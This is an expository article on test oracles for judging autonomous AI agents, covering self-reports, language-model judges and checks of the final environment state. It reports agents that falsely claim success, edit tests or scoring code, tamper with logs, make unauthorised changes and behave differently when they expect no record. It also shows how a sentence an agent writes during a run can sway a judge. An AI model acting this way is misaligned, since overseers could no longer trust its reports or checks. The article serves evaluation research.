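# Ground-truth oracles for evaluating the behaviour of autonomous AI agents

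## What a test oracle is and why agents make one hard to build

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that decides whether the system under test behaved acceptably in a test. For a calculator adding 2 and 2, the oracle can compare the output with 4. If nobody knows the correct output in advance, testers need another way to judge the result, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

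Evaluators of AI agents now face the same problem. An agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop, so that it can carry out tasks on files, databases and websites. Evaluators want to know whether the agent did the task and whether it did anything unsafe along the way. The two easiest ways to find out are to believe the agent's account and to have a second language model read the record of the run. Both methods are oracles, but they are sometimes wrong. Over almost fifty years, testers have developed other kinds of oracle, some of which need no judgement from a model.

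### Oracles, ground truth and the two kinds of error

The standard definition comes from Barr, Harman and colleagues, in their 2015 survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They start from a test activity sequence, which is a list, in order of time, of stimuli and responses. A stimulus is anything that can change the observable behaviour of the system: the explicit input, but also the configuration or the contents of a database. A response is anything a tester can observe, from the printed output to the state of the database afterwards or the time the program took. If TA is the set of all such sequences, a test oracle is a partial function

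D : TA → {true, false}

where true means "accept". The function is partial because D need not have a value for every sequence. An oracle that checks the size of refunds has no verdict on a run without a refund. A probabilistic test oracle, also partial, returns a number between 0 and 1 instead:

D̃ : TA → [0, 1]

This version suits cases where the oracle can offer only a probability that the run is acceptable, or where some imprecision is tolerable.

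To say how good an oracle is, Barr and colleagues introduce a second, imaginary one. The ground truth G is a total function, with a value for every sequence, and that value is always right. Nobody has access to G except in trivial cases. It serves as the standard for two properties:

- D is sound if D(a) implies G(a), for every sequence a.
- D is complete if G(a) implies D(a), for every sequence a.

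In a safety test the sequence is a run of the agent. An oracle is sound if it rejects every unacceptable run, so that it misses no violations, and complete if it accepts every acceptable run, so that it raises no false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by rejecting every run, and completeness alone by accepting every run, but in general no oracle has both properties.

Which one to give up depends on how the oracle is used. Before a release, most evaluators would prefer false alarms, which a person can look into afterwards, to missed violations, which nobody looks at again. But suppose one run in a hundred is unsafe, and an oracle catches every unsafe run and also rejects 5 percent of the good ones. Then about five of every six rejections are false, and reviewers who find this out may stop reading them carefully.

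Barr and colleagues relax the definition for probabilistic oracles. D̃ is probabilistically sound if P(D̃(w) = 1) > ½ + ε implies G(w), where ε is a margin large enough to matter. Completeness is again the converse. Because the oracle beats chance by that margin, a tester can query it repeatedly on the same run to become as confident as desired. Repeated queries correct only random error, however. A judge that accepts a particular bad run four times out of five does not meet the definition, and taking a majority vote over more queries makes the wrong verdict more likely.

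The distinction between D and G is easy to overlook in practice. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, points out that evaluators treat an agent benchmark's reward function, the code that decides whether a run passed, as the definition of success. They therefore assume that D equals G, and nobody tests that assumption.

### The history of the term and the four classes of oracle

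Barr and colleagues trace the term to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a 1981 text quoted by the software-testing blog DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output, such as a table, a set of hand-calculated values, a simulation or an informal statement of requirements. Elaine Weyuker argued in the early 1980s that for many programs, obtaining such a mechanism is impractical.

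According to *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of the subject, many practitioners grasped the extent of the problem only in 1998, when Doug Hoffman argued that nobody can fully specify the state of a system before or after a test. A program that adds 2 and 2 may return 4 and still take ten hours, corrupt the memory or send a page to the printer. The essay therefore calls every oracle "incomplete", meaning that none checks everything. In Barr and colleagues' terms, this mainly threatens soundness. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) added the oracle to an existing formal account of testing and remarked that earlier foundational work had largely overlooked it.

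By then the practical literature was large. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four classes.

Specified oracles (317 publications) judge behaviour against a description of what the system should do, such as a formal model, a condition that must hold after an operation, or an assertion in the code. For agents, they include state checks and path checks. A state check is code that tests the environment's state before and after a run against a written condition. This may include a frame condition, which requires that nothing changed except what the task called for. Path checks are rules about the order or content of the agent's actions, whatever the final state.

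Derived oracles (245) take their standard from a source other than a specification, such as documentation, earlier executions or another version of the program. One example is a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to do the same job. Differential comparisons between agents developed from this idea. Evaluators run different systems or versions on the same input and examine where they differ. Metamorphic relations, which should hold between runs of one system on related inputs, are also derived oracles. Barr and colleagues concede that these relations could be classed as specified oracles, since they are properties of the ground truth, but testers usually find them by inspecting the system.

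Implicit oracles (76) rely on general knowledge that applies to nearly every program, for example that a crash is a fault. An agent that repeats the same action until it reaches its step limit gives a comparable signal. These signals help little with safety, because an agent can copy private data to the wrong place without crashing or looping.

The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatable oracle is available and a person has to decide. This research aims to reduce that person's work by using fewer test cases or making them shorter and easier to read.

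A language model that acts as judge has no fixed place in this scheme, because the term "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is computed but not what justifies it. Mughal and Bilal (2026) draw this distinction in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies that use language models to test ordinary software. If the judge applies a written policy, its verdict rests on a specification and it belongs with the specified oracles. If it relies on what the model absorbed in training, its verdict rests on the model's own knowledge, a source of authority that has no counterpart in the 2015 survey. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reach a verdict without any specification.

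The agent's self-report, its own statement of what it did, whether it succeeded, or why, is an even worse fit because it is one of the responses an oracle is supposed to check. An oracle that uses the self-report as its verdict accepts every run in which the agent claims success, and it does not meet Howden's requirement that the mechanism be external.

### Agents, trajectories and environment state

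Ordinary programs mostly take an input and return an output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes agents as reactive systems that observe an environment, act on it and observe the result, and may repeat this for hundreds of steps. Evaluators also test more than the language model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the agent as the model together with its harness, the software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls.

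The trajectory is the full record of a run: messages, tool calls, tool outputs and any recorded reasoning. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write it as

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ is the opening context with the instructions, G_k is what the model generates at step k, R_k is what the environment returns, and ⊕ joins the pieces end to end. The tool outputs belong in the record because each influences everything the model generates afterwards.

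The environment state is the contents of the files, databases and applications that the agent can change, and it may not match what the trajectory reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an influential benchmark of customer-service agents, uses a database as the state, and the agent can reach it only through tool calls. Each call changes the database deterministically, but the conversation with the customer is random because a second language model plays the customer.

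Agent benchmarks fit the older definition of a test oracle. Chen maps a benchmark task to a test case, the agent to the system under test and the reward function to the oracle. The stimuli are the request, the initial database and the customer's replies. The responses are the agent's messages, its tool calls and the final database. Oracles for agents differ largely in which of these they use.

### Four features that make agents hard to judge

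An agent can often complete a task correctly in more than one way. It may look up a booking before or after asking for the customer's name, and it may word its answer differently each time. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". An oracle that compares each run with one recorded good run will therefore fail some correct runs. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by writing tasks so narrowly that only one final database could be right, whatever the conversation. They ran each task in their retail set more than 40 times and checked those that the agent seldom passed for remaining ambiguities.

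Even this does not always hold. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic considers the agent's solution better, which would make the failure a false alarm. An airline that never meant to leave the loophole open might agree with the verdict, so the ground truth depends on whose interests the test is meant to protect.

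Bjarnason and colleagues measured random variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They tested three models, each at two temperature settings and in two harnesses, and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst repetitions differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of bugs fixed. Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls random sampling, to zero did not help, because the software that runs the models introduces variation of its own. One agent fixed 34.4 percent of the bugs on an average attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent in all five.

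The three models are weaker than the best current ones, but the effect also appears in other models and outside programming. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a model that scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another from the same starting state. In the experiments in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54 percent of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was noise between runs.

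An oracle's verdict therefore applies to a single run, so evaluating the agent requires verdicts on many runs. An agent that skips a safety check in 5 percent of its runs has a 60 percent chance of completing ten test runs without skipping it, and even a perfect oracle would not change that.

**Side effects outside the task.** Hoffman's point about printers and memory applies even more strongly to agents, because their purpose is to change things. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. Each task explicitly lists the changes the user has authorised. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 5.5 to 25.9 percent. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorised change. In one example, the user wants a single meeting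 cancelled, but the agent cancels the whole series.

The 12.8 percent includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask a question first and any change counts against it. Without these tasks, the figure is 4.1 percent. The benchmark records only whether the agent exceeded its permission and doesn't measure how much harm resulted. Still, even 4 percent is a lot for an agent that handles thousands of requests, and an oracle that checks only the requested result would accept all of these runs.

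An oracle is harder to build when the agent has access to the evidence used to judge it. Agents that can write files and run commands can sometimes edit their own tests. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models had raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. NIST, the US standards institute, adds that another evaluator, Scale AI, caught models searching the internet for the answers to benchmark questions.

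A larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents spent days looking for ways to make the scorer accept their cheats and tried to tamper with logs. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that an oracle's evidence must correspond to the run being judged, and that with agents the reported trace may not be authentic. The classical definition of an oracle takes the sequence of stimuli and responses as given, but an agent's trajectory is a log that the agent itself may have tampered with.

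### The refund example

Every kind of oracle can be tried on the same invented task. An airline customer with two bookings asks the airline's agent to cancel one and refund the $240 he paid for it. The agent can look up customers, verify an identity, cancel bookings, issue refunds and send messages, and the database behind these tools also holds card numbers. Company policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before it changes anything. In the correct final state, one booking is cancelled, one refund of $240 is recorded, and everything else is unchanged.

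| Run | What the agent does | Final database | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verifies the identity, cancels the booking, refunds 240 dollars, reports this | Right | Acceptable |
| B | Reports that it has cancelled and refunded, but changes nothing | Unchanged | Unacceptable |
| C | Does everything in run A and also cancels the second booking | One cancellation too many | Unacceptable |
| D | Skips the identity check, then cancels and refunds correctly | Right | Unacceptable |
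| E | Does everything in run A and also tries to export card numbers; an access control blocks the attempt | Right | Unacceptable |
| F (a pair) | Verifies the identity in one run; skips the check in the other, where the prompt states that the company keeps no logs | Right both times | Unacceptable as a pair |

The set-up resembles the airline tasks of τ-bench. In place of the identity check, the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires the agent to list the details of any change and obtain an explicit yes before making it. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that an agent could break such a rule and still receive full marks, and this is still possible in current tests. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which adapts the same tasks, scores the final database and the facts the agent had to tell the customer. A language model also judges compliance with the policy, but its verdict carries zero weight,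 so Run D would pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such results "corrupt success".

Some of the verdicts in the table are open to argument. Run D is unacceptable even though the customer was who he said he was and nobody lost anything. The agent skipped the identity check, so it had no way of telling him from an impostor. In run E, the access control blocked the agent's attempt and the database shows no trace of it. The run should still fail a test of the agent, because the next system the agent works on may lack that protection, though in a test of the whole installation it might fairly count as a success for the access control.

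The first run in pair F looks like run A and the second looks like run D, so an oracle that judges one run at a time can at best reject the second for the missing check. Only a comparison of the two runs shows that the agent behaves differently when it expects no record. The definition allows this comparison, because a test activity sequence may contain several executions of the same system, and the oracle D can then accept or reject the pair as a whole.

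## Self-report and language-model judges

In run B of the refund example, the agent tells the customer that it has cancelled his booking and refunded his money, but the database has not changed. An evaluator who relies on the agent's report accepts the run. A language-model judge may catch the error, depending on the question and the parts of the run it is given.

### Claims of completion, status fields and stated reasons

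A claim of completion is an agent's statement in ordinary language, usually in its last message, that it has done all or part of the task. Evaluators can compare the claim with the tool calls or with the environment state. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for file reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models jobs such as checking a billing service's code for security problems, and made sure the files fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 percent it did not disclose the gap.

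In a study by Smyth and colleagues, agents missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32.4 percent in runs where they covered every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so these rates don't carry over to agents' work in general.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent of them. Often the agent had also done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the developer's pull request tracked a different branch. Another reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version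 was the old one.

A status field is a self-report with a fixed set of values, such as "success" and "fail". Code can read it without interpreting prose, but the agent still chooses the value. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, payment, music and shopping apps, the agent writes a status to a database when it finishes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts these values in 8,190 runs by four agent designs. Two designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", so their status carries no information about the outcome. The other two wrote "fail" in 454 runs, all of which had failed by Advani's counts. They also wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, but 1,425 of those had failed.

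Errors in self-report almost entirely overstate success. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of using a model's internal activity to detect false reports, calls a run unfaithful when the agent reports completing more than it did. The researchers also checked successful runs for agents that told the user they had failed, and found none. As an oracle, self-report raises few false alarms but misses many violations. An evaluator can usually believe an agent that admits failure, but a claim of success is weak evidence.

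An agent may state a reason for what it did, for example that it skipped the identity check because the customer had already given his name. The tool record can show whether he gave it, but not whether that was why the agent skipped the check. Reasoning written during the run has the same weakness. Among the models that Advani studied on customer-service tasks, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the largest share of failures that ended in a false claim of success, and its reasoning typically contained arguments that an action should have worked but no check of whether it had. To test a stated reason, evaluators have to change the circumstance given as the reason and run the agent again.

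### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

Advani mainly studies false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the environment state shows that it did not. He took 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, with agents built on eight model families. The benchmark's code compares the final state with the correct one, and by that measure 1,730 runs had failed.

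He then sorted the failures by matching their closing messages against two lists of text patterns. The first list covered claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set". The second covered admissions and requests, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" or "shall I proceed". He classed a failed run as a false success if it matched only the first list, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither.

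| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last row contains 616 false successes, or 6.2 percent of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani suggests that the telecom figure is so low because the simulated customer can check the state independently. But he leaves this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only such domain in the data and has only 15 false successes.

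The labels depend on how the agent words its report. A human annotator who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the patterns on 91.5 percent of them, but that sample left out the ambiguous runs. Even better patterns could mislabel a truthful report, because the benchmark fails a run if anything in the final state is wrong, while the patterns only detect a claim that something was done. These rules would label run C of the refund example a false success because of its extra cancellation, although everything in the agent's report may be true.

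AppWorld's status field provides a check on the labels because it doesn't rely on text patterns. Advani examined failed runs in which the agent had written a status, including only the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. The agents had reported success in 75.8 percent of these 1,879 runs. They used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is poor evidence about current agents, but it does show that false success is not an artefact of the text patterns.

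### What a judge sees, what it answers and how that becomes a verdict

A language-model judge is a probabilistic oracle. It often gives a confidence score, and it may give different answers to the same input. The evaluator decides what material the judge receives, what question it answers and how to convert its answer into a verdict. Each of these decisions can change the result as much as the choice of model.

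Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, varied the first two on a simulated refund desk. The desk's written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund, much as the refund example requires an identity check. He made 300 faulty runs, each by inserting one error into a correct run, and compared them with 100 clean runs. Four of the six types of error left the final reply identical, word for word. For those types, a judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply had the same input for the faulty run as for the clean one.

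That judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, still flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these errors, depending on the type. It had not detected them, because it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi measures real detection by the difference between the two rates:

Δ = P(judge rejects the faulty run) − P(judge rejects the same run without the fault)

For the judge that saw only the reply, Δ was zero on all four types. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught 99 percent of the faulty runs (its recall) but could not tell good runs from bad.

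The instructions also mattered. When the larger model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, Δ fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Even when told to check each step, it seldom compared the reply with the record. Mohammadi added one of four invented statements, such as a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, to otherwise correct replies. The judge always caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Both models are small and the errors are artificial, so larger judges may well do better. But the argument about identical inputs holds for any judge that sees only the request and the reply, however capable it is.

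In a safety test, the question also has to define what counts as a violation. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) has separate questions for whether the agent stayed within its permission and whether it did anything unsafe, even at the user's request. A blocked attempt counts against the agent if the operation was unauthorised or unsafe in itself. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only actions that the agent carried out. Both rules are reasonable, but they would give different rates of unsafe behaviour for the same runs.

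The last step is to turn the answer into a verdict. Advani asked his judges whether the agent had completed the task and how confident they were, on a scale c from 0 to 1, and computed a suspicion score:

s = 1 − c if the judge answers "completed"
s = c if the judge answers "not completed"

An evaluator then picks a threshold and rejects every run that scores above it. A lower threshold means fewer missed violations but more false alarms. The evaluator can also ask the same judge several times and take the majority answer. Mohammadi tried this with three answers per run and found no measurable gain, because the judge repeated its errors. Of the 42 invented promises that the majority missed, the judge missed 32 in all three answers.

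### Advani's test of judges

Advani gave 295 τ²-bench runs to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The runs were divided roughly evenly among false successes, true successes and honest failures. Each judge worked under five conditions. In three of them, it received the full trajectory, the trajectory without its closing message, or only the user's requests and the tool calls with their results. In the other two, it received the full trajectory plus either a checklist or instructions to go through the run turn by turn.

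He measured the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false success f gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success t, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(f) > s(t)) + ½ P(s(f) = s(t))

A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the judge tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order. The score doesn't depend on the threshold, so a judge cannot raise it simply by being stricter.

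The best result under any condition was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, and several results were below 0.5. Three of the judges were also tested with the benchmark's own specification in the prompt, including the list of expected actions. Advani compares Sonnet's score with the specification, 0.632, to its best result and concludes that the judges had the information but did not use it. The fairer comparison is with the same prompt without the specification, where Sonnet scored 0.576. The specification helped Sonnet and GPT-4o a little and made no difference to Llama.

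For AppWorld, Advani showed three of the judges only the sequence of calls the agent had made, and the best AUROC was 0.537. This figure is much weaker evidence than the one from τ²-bench, because the judges were asked whether the agent had completed its task, and the AUROC compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and give both groups the same score, which produces an AUROC of 0.5.

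Advani's explanation is that judges reward the appearance of completion. In τ²-bench, three judges rated runs that ended with confident claims as more complete than runs that ended with admissions, by 0.27 to 0.36 on the suspicion scale, whatever the actual outcome. When he had GPT-4o rewrite only the closing messages of honest failures in a confident tone, the two judges he tested reversed about a quarter of their verdicts. Confident language therefore misleads judges, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message improved four of the five judges only slightly or moderately and made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse.

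AppWorld has no closing messages, and Advani thinks judges took long sequences of actions as a sign of success. The evidence for this is mixed. On the hardest tasks, false successes averaged 51 calls and honest failures 34, but on the easiest tasks, false successes averaged 23 and honest failures 37.

Advani compared the judges with simple classifiers that use only the frequency of words or calls. On tasks outside their training data, these reached an AUROC of 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. If reviewers can look at a tenth of all τ²-bench runs, the classifier finds 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge finds 13 percent, though half the runs the classifier flags are false alarms. But the classifiers were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmarks, while the judges had no labelled examples. When he trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs,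 or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Such a classifier can help reviewers decide which runs to read first, but it does not establish whether, for example, a refund exists.

### Newer judges and known biases

All five of Advani's judges date from 2025 or earlier. Judges from 2026 do better on related tasks, though their results are not directly comparable with his. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in agents' work reports, giving it access to the record of the work. With a single plain question as the prompt, the model found 59.7 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 78.8 percent of its flags were correct. The researchers then kept the model and evidence the same but had it check the claims one by one, using a list of typical discrepancies. This change in procedure raised the share of such claims found to 87.0 percent and the share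 of correct flags to 90.9 percent.

The usual standard for safety verdicts is agreement with people. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manually verified safety labels on 89.7 percent of 300 interactions, but these were conversations without tool use. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) is closer to the agent setting, with two people labelling each of 160 trajectories. GPT-5.4 agreed with the individual labels 78.1 percent of the time, while the two people agreed with each other on 80.0 percent of the trajectories. Where the people agreed, GPT-5.4 matched them 85.2 percent of the time. By this measure it is about as good as another annotator, and much of its disagreement with the labels comes from trajectories on which the people also disagreed.

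Average agreement can still hide systematic errors. According to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), work on chatbots identified three biases in 2023: judges are influenced by the order of the two answers they compare, prefer longer answers and favour their own output. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds biases specific to trajectories. A judge may prefer a longer run even if the extra steps are useless, or overlook calls that use the wrong values or a tool that does not exist. In tests on mobile phones, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that some judges wrongly accepted a run because the final screen looked right or because they missed a condition such as "cheapest". Others rejected good runs because the change was not visible on the screen. A panel of different judges can reduce the biases of individual models, but not errors that the models share with each other or with the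 agent.

Judges that can investigate with tools are still open to suggestion. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and open files. They recorded each judge's verdict, then repeated the test after telling the judge, in one added sentence, that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40 percent of the correct verdicts. In most of their reversals, the two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, wrote the right conclusion before giving a final verdict that contradicted it.

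A warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced these reversals from 18 to 5 percent for Sonnet 4.6. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the sentence corrected when it was right, from 30 to 12 percent. When the researchers placed the sentence inside the trajectory, as one of the agent's own messages, it still had about half its effect. An agent can therefore influence a judge through what it writes during the run, so a judge that reads those messages is not fully independent of the agent's self-report.

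### OpenAgentSafety: rules and a judge on the same runs

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) applied two oracles to every run. GPT-4o generated the benchmark's 356 tasks from 80 hand-written ones, and the researchers then checked its output. The agent works in an isolated environment with a command line, a file system, a browser and local copies of office websites. It also exchanges messages with simulated colleagues and customers, some of whom try to manipulate it. The risks include leaked passwords, deleted files and unauthorised discounts.

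The first oracle is a task-specific script that checks the final state for particular unsafe outcomes, such as the deletion of a file that should have been protected. The second is a GPT-4.1 judge that assigns one of four labels based on the agent's reasoning and actions. "Safe" means that the agent refused or did the task safely, and "failure" means that it never reached the dangerous part. "Complete/unsafe" means that the agent carried out an unsafe task, and "incomplete/unsafe" means that it only attempted one.

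Both oracles found unsafe behaviour in 49.06 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's runs, leaving aside those in which it never reached the dangerous part. The identical totals conceal many different verdicts. In 14.95 percent of cases the scripts found an unsafe outcome in a run that the judge had called safe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report disagreement only in this direction, but the rest follows by arithmetic. If the totals are equal, the judge must have rejected just as many runs that the scripts accepted:

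| Claude Sonnet 4, percent of runs | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts: unsafe | 34.11 | 14.95 | 49.06 |
| Scripts: safe | 14.95 | 35.99 | 50.94 |
| Total | 49.06 | 50.94 | 100 |

The two oracles thus disagree on about 30 percent of the runs, and at least one of them rejects 64 percent. This assumes that the 14.95 percent refers to the same runs as the totals. If it refers to all 356 tasks, the disagreement is larger. For other models, the totals themselves differ. With o3-mini as the agent, the judge labelled 72.73 percent of runs unsafe and the scripts labelled 32.32 percent unsafe.

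The script and the judge miss cases for different reasons. If an agent tries to delete a protected file and the system refuses, the final state is the same as if the agent had never tried, so the script passes the run. The script also misses harmful content in messages and cannot distinguish a careful agent from one that got stuck at the login page. The judge can detect an attempted deletion, but it tends to miss unsafe behaviour that the agent does not put into words. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that when an agent carried out an improper request through tool calls without commenting on it, judges often failed to count this as compliance. Many of the disagreements concerned security and credentials, where the unsafe act is a small technical detail in a long record.

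To check the judge, two experts labelled 100 runs in which GPT-4o was the agent, and agreed with each other on 94 percent. In the published comparison, the experts labelled 71.7 percent of runs unsafe, 20.7 percent failures and 7.6 percent safe. The judge labelled only 35.9 percent unsafe and 42.4 percent failures, often because it mistook an error message for the end of the attempt. It disagreed with the experts on 39.1 percent of the runs. The study did not test the scripts against the experts' labels, so it does not show whether the scripts or the judge are more accurate.

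A judge can also be too strict. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, compared an older judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with human labels. Among responses that drew on memory, the judge missed 2 of 177 unsafe ones and rejected 112 of 678 safe ones. Evaluators have to measure both error rates for each task and prompt. They can then correct an estimate of how often an agent is unsafe, but not the verdict on any single run.

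### The case for judges

The best argument for judges is that many safety requirements concern meaning. A judge can assess what a message means to its recipient, or whether a series of harmless steps adds up to something harmful. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentAuditor* that rules are efficient and easy to inspect, but handle implicit or new risks poorly and take a lot of work to write and maintain. In OpenAgentSafety, the scripts are specific to each task, and good ones often needed several revisions after the researchers had seen what agents did, whereas one judge prompt served for all 356 tasks.

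Luo and colleagues improve the judge by giving it similar past cases, each with an explanation of the verdict. With these cases, a Gemini model was 96.1 percent accurate on R-Judge, an existing collection of labelled agent runs. The past cases come with correct labels from the same data set, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of task. For their own collection of 2,293 runs, Luo and colleagues provide both strict and lenient labels for ambiguous cases, because people apply different standards. A judge can follow either standard if the prompt describes it.

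Asking narrower questions can also improve a judge. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) evaluated agents that test computer networks by attacking them, with an average of 138 tool calls per run. It divided good conduct into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether the agent avoided creating new processes where it could. Code that decides when a process was avoidable would be hard to write. The best judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human experts, where F1 combines recall with the share of positive verdicts that are correct and has a maximum of 1. That is good enough to help a reviewer, but the judge still gets a fair number of answers wrong.

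The main argument against judges is that their verdicts depend on things unrelated to the run. Brown and colleagues changed verdicts with a single sentence. Mohammadi repeated one of his tests two months later with the same model but a newer version of the software that ran it and a slightly different answer format. The judge that saw only the reply changed its verdict on 111 of 400 runs. He checked the answer format separately and found it made no difference. A script gives the same verdict on the same state every time, and when it is wrong, someone can find and correct the faulty line.

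Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by using the judge only for what code cannot decide. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* uses code for violations that show directly in tool arguments, results or changes of state, and a judge for those that require interpreting the request or the meaning of an action. Smyth and colleagues went further by using code to identify which files the agent had read, then giving the judge this list and the agent's report, but not the trajectory. The judge only had to decide whether the report claimed more than the list supported, so it could not mistake a confident report for evidence that the agent had read the files.

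### Runs B and E

Run B passes under self-report, and a judge that sees only the request and the reply does no better, because the reply can be identical to the one in run A. The full trajectory contains no call that cancels a booking or issues a refund, so a judge that compares the report with the calls should reject the run. However, that judge has to detect a missing call when the closing message says the task was done, and Advani's judges did badly in that situation. If a faulty tool had returned "refund issued" without changing the database, even a judge that read the trajectory perfectly would have accepted the run.

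Run E, in which the agent tried to export card numbers and was blocked, also passes under self-report. Checking the report for false claims would not help, because it contains none and only omits the attempt. A judge with the full trajectory can see both the attempt and the refusal. It should reject the run under the rule in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, since the export was unauthorised from the start, but accept it under a rule that counts only completed actions. The evaluator has to specify the rule in the prompt, and the first rule suits a test of the agent itself. A script that examines only the final database accepts run E whichever rule the judge follows.

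## Checking the final state of the environment

A state check takes no account of what the agent wrote or of the order in which it acted. It is a predicate

v(S₀, S_f) ∈ {accept, reject}

where S₀ is the environment state before the run and S_f is the state afterwards. A confident closing message therefore cannot influence a state check, but neither can a serious violation that leaves no mark on the state.

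### Building a state check for the refund example

The evaluator begins by listing the acceptable end states. Call the booking that the customer wants to cancel b₁ and his other booking b₂. In every acceptable end state, b₁ has the status "cancelled" and the refunds table contains a new entry of $240 for it. There are many such states, because the database gives every refund a new reference number and records the time. The evaluator must also decide whether to accept variations, such as two refunds of $120, which would still give the customer his money back. The example requires a single refund, so states with two refunds are not on the list.

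The list then becomes a positive condition, which states what the agent had to bring about:

P(S₀, S_f): b₁ has the status "cancelled" in S_f, and S_f contains a refund of $240 for b₁ that is not in S₀.

The comparison with S₀ matters because an old refund could otherwise satisfy the condition.

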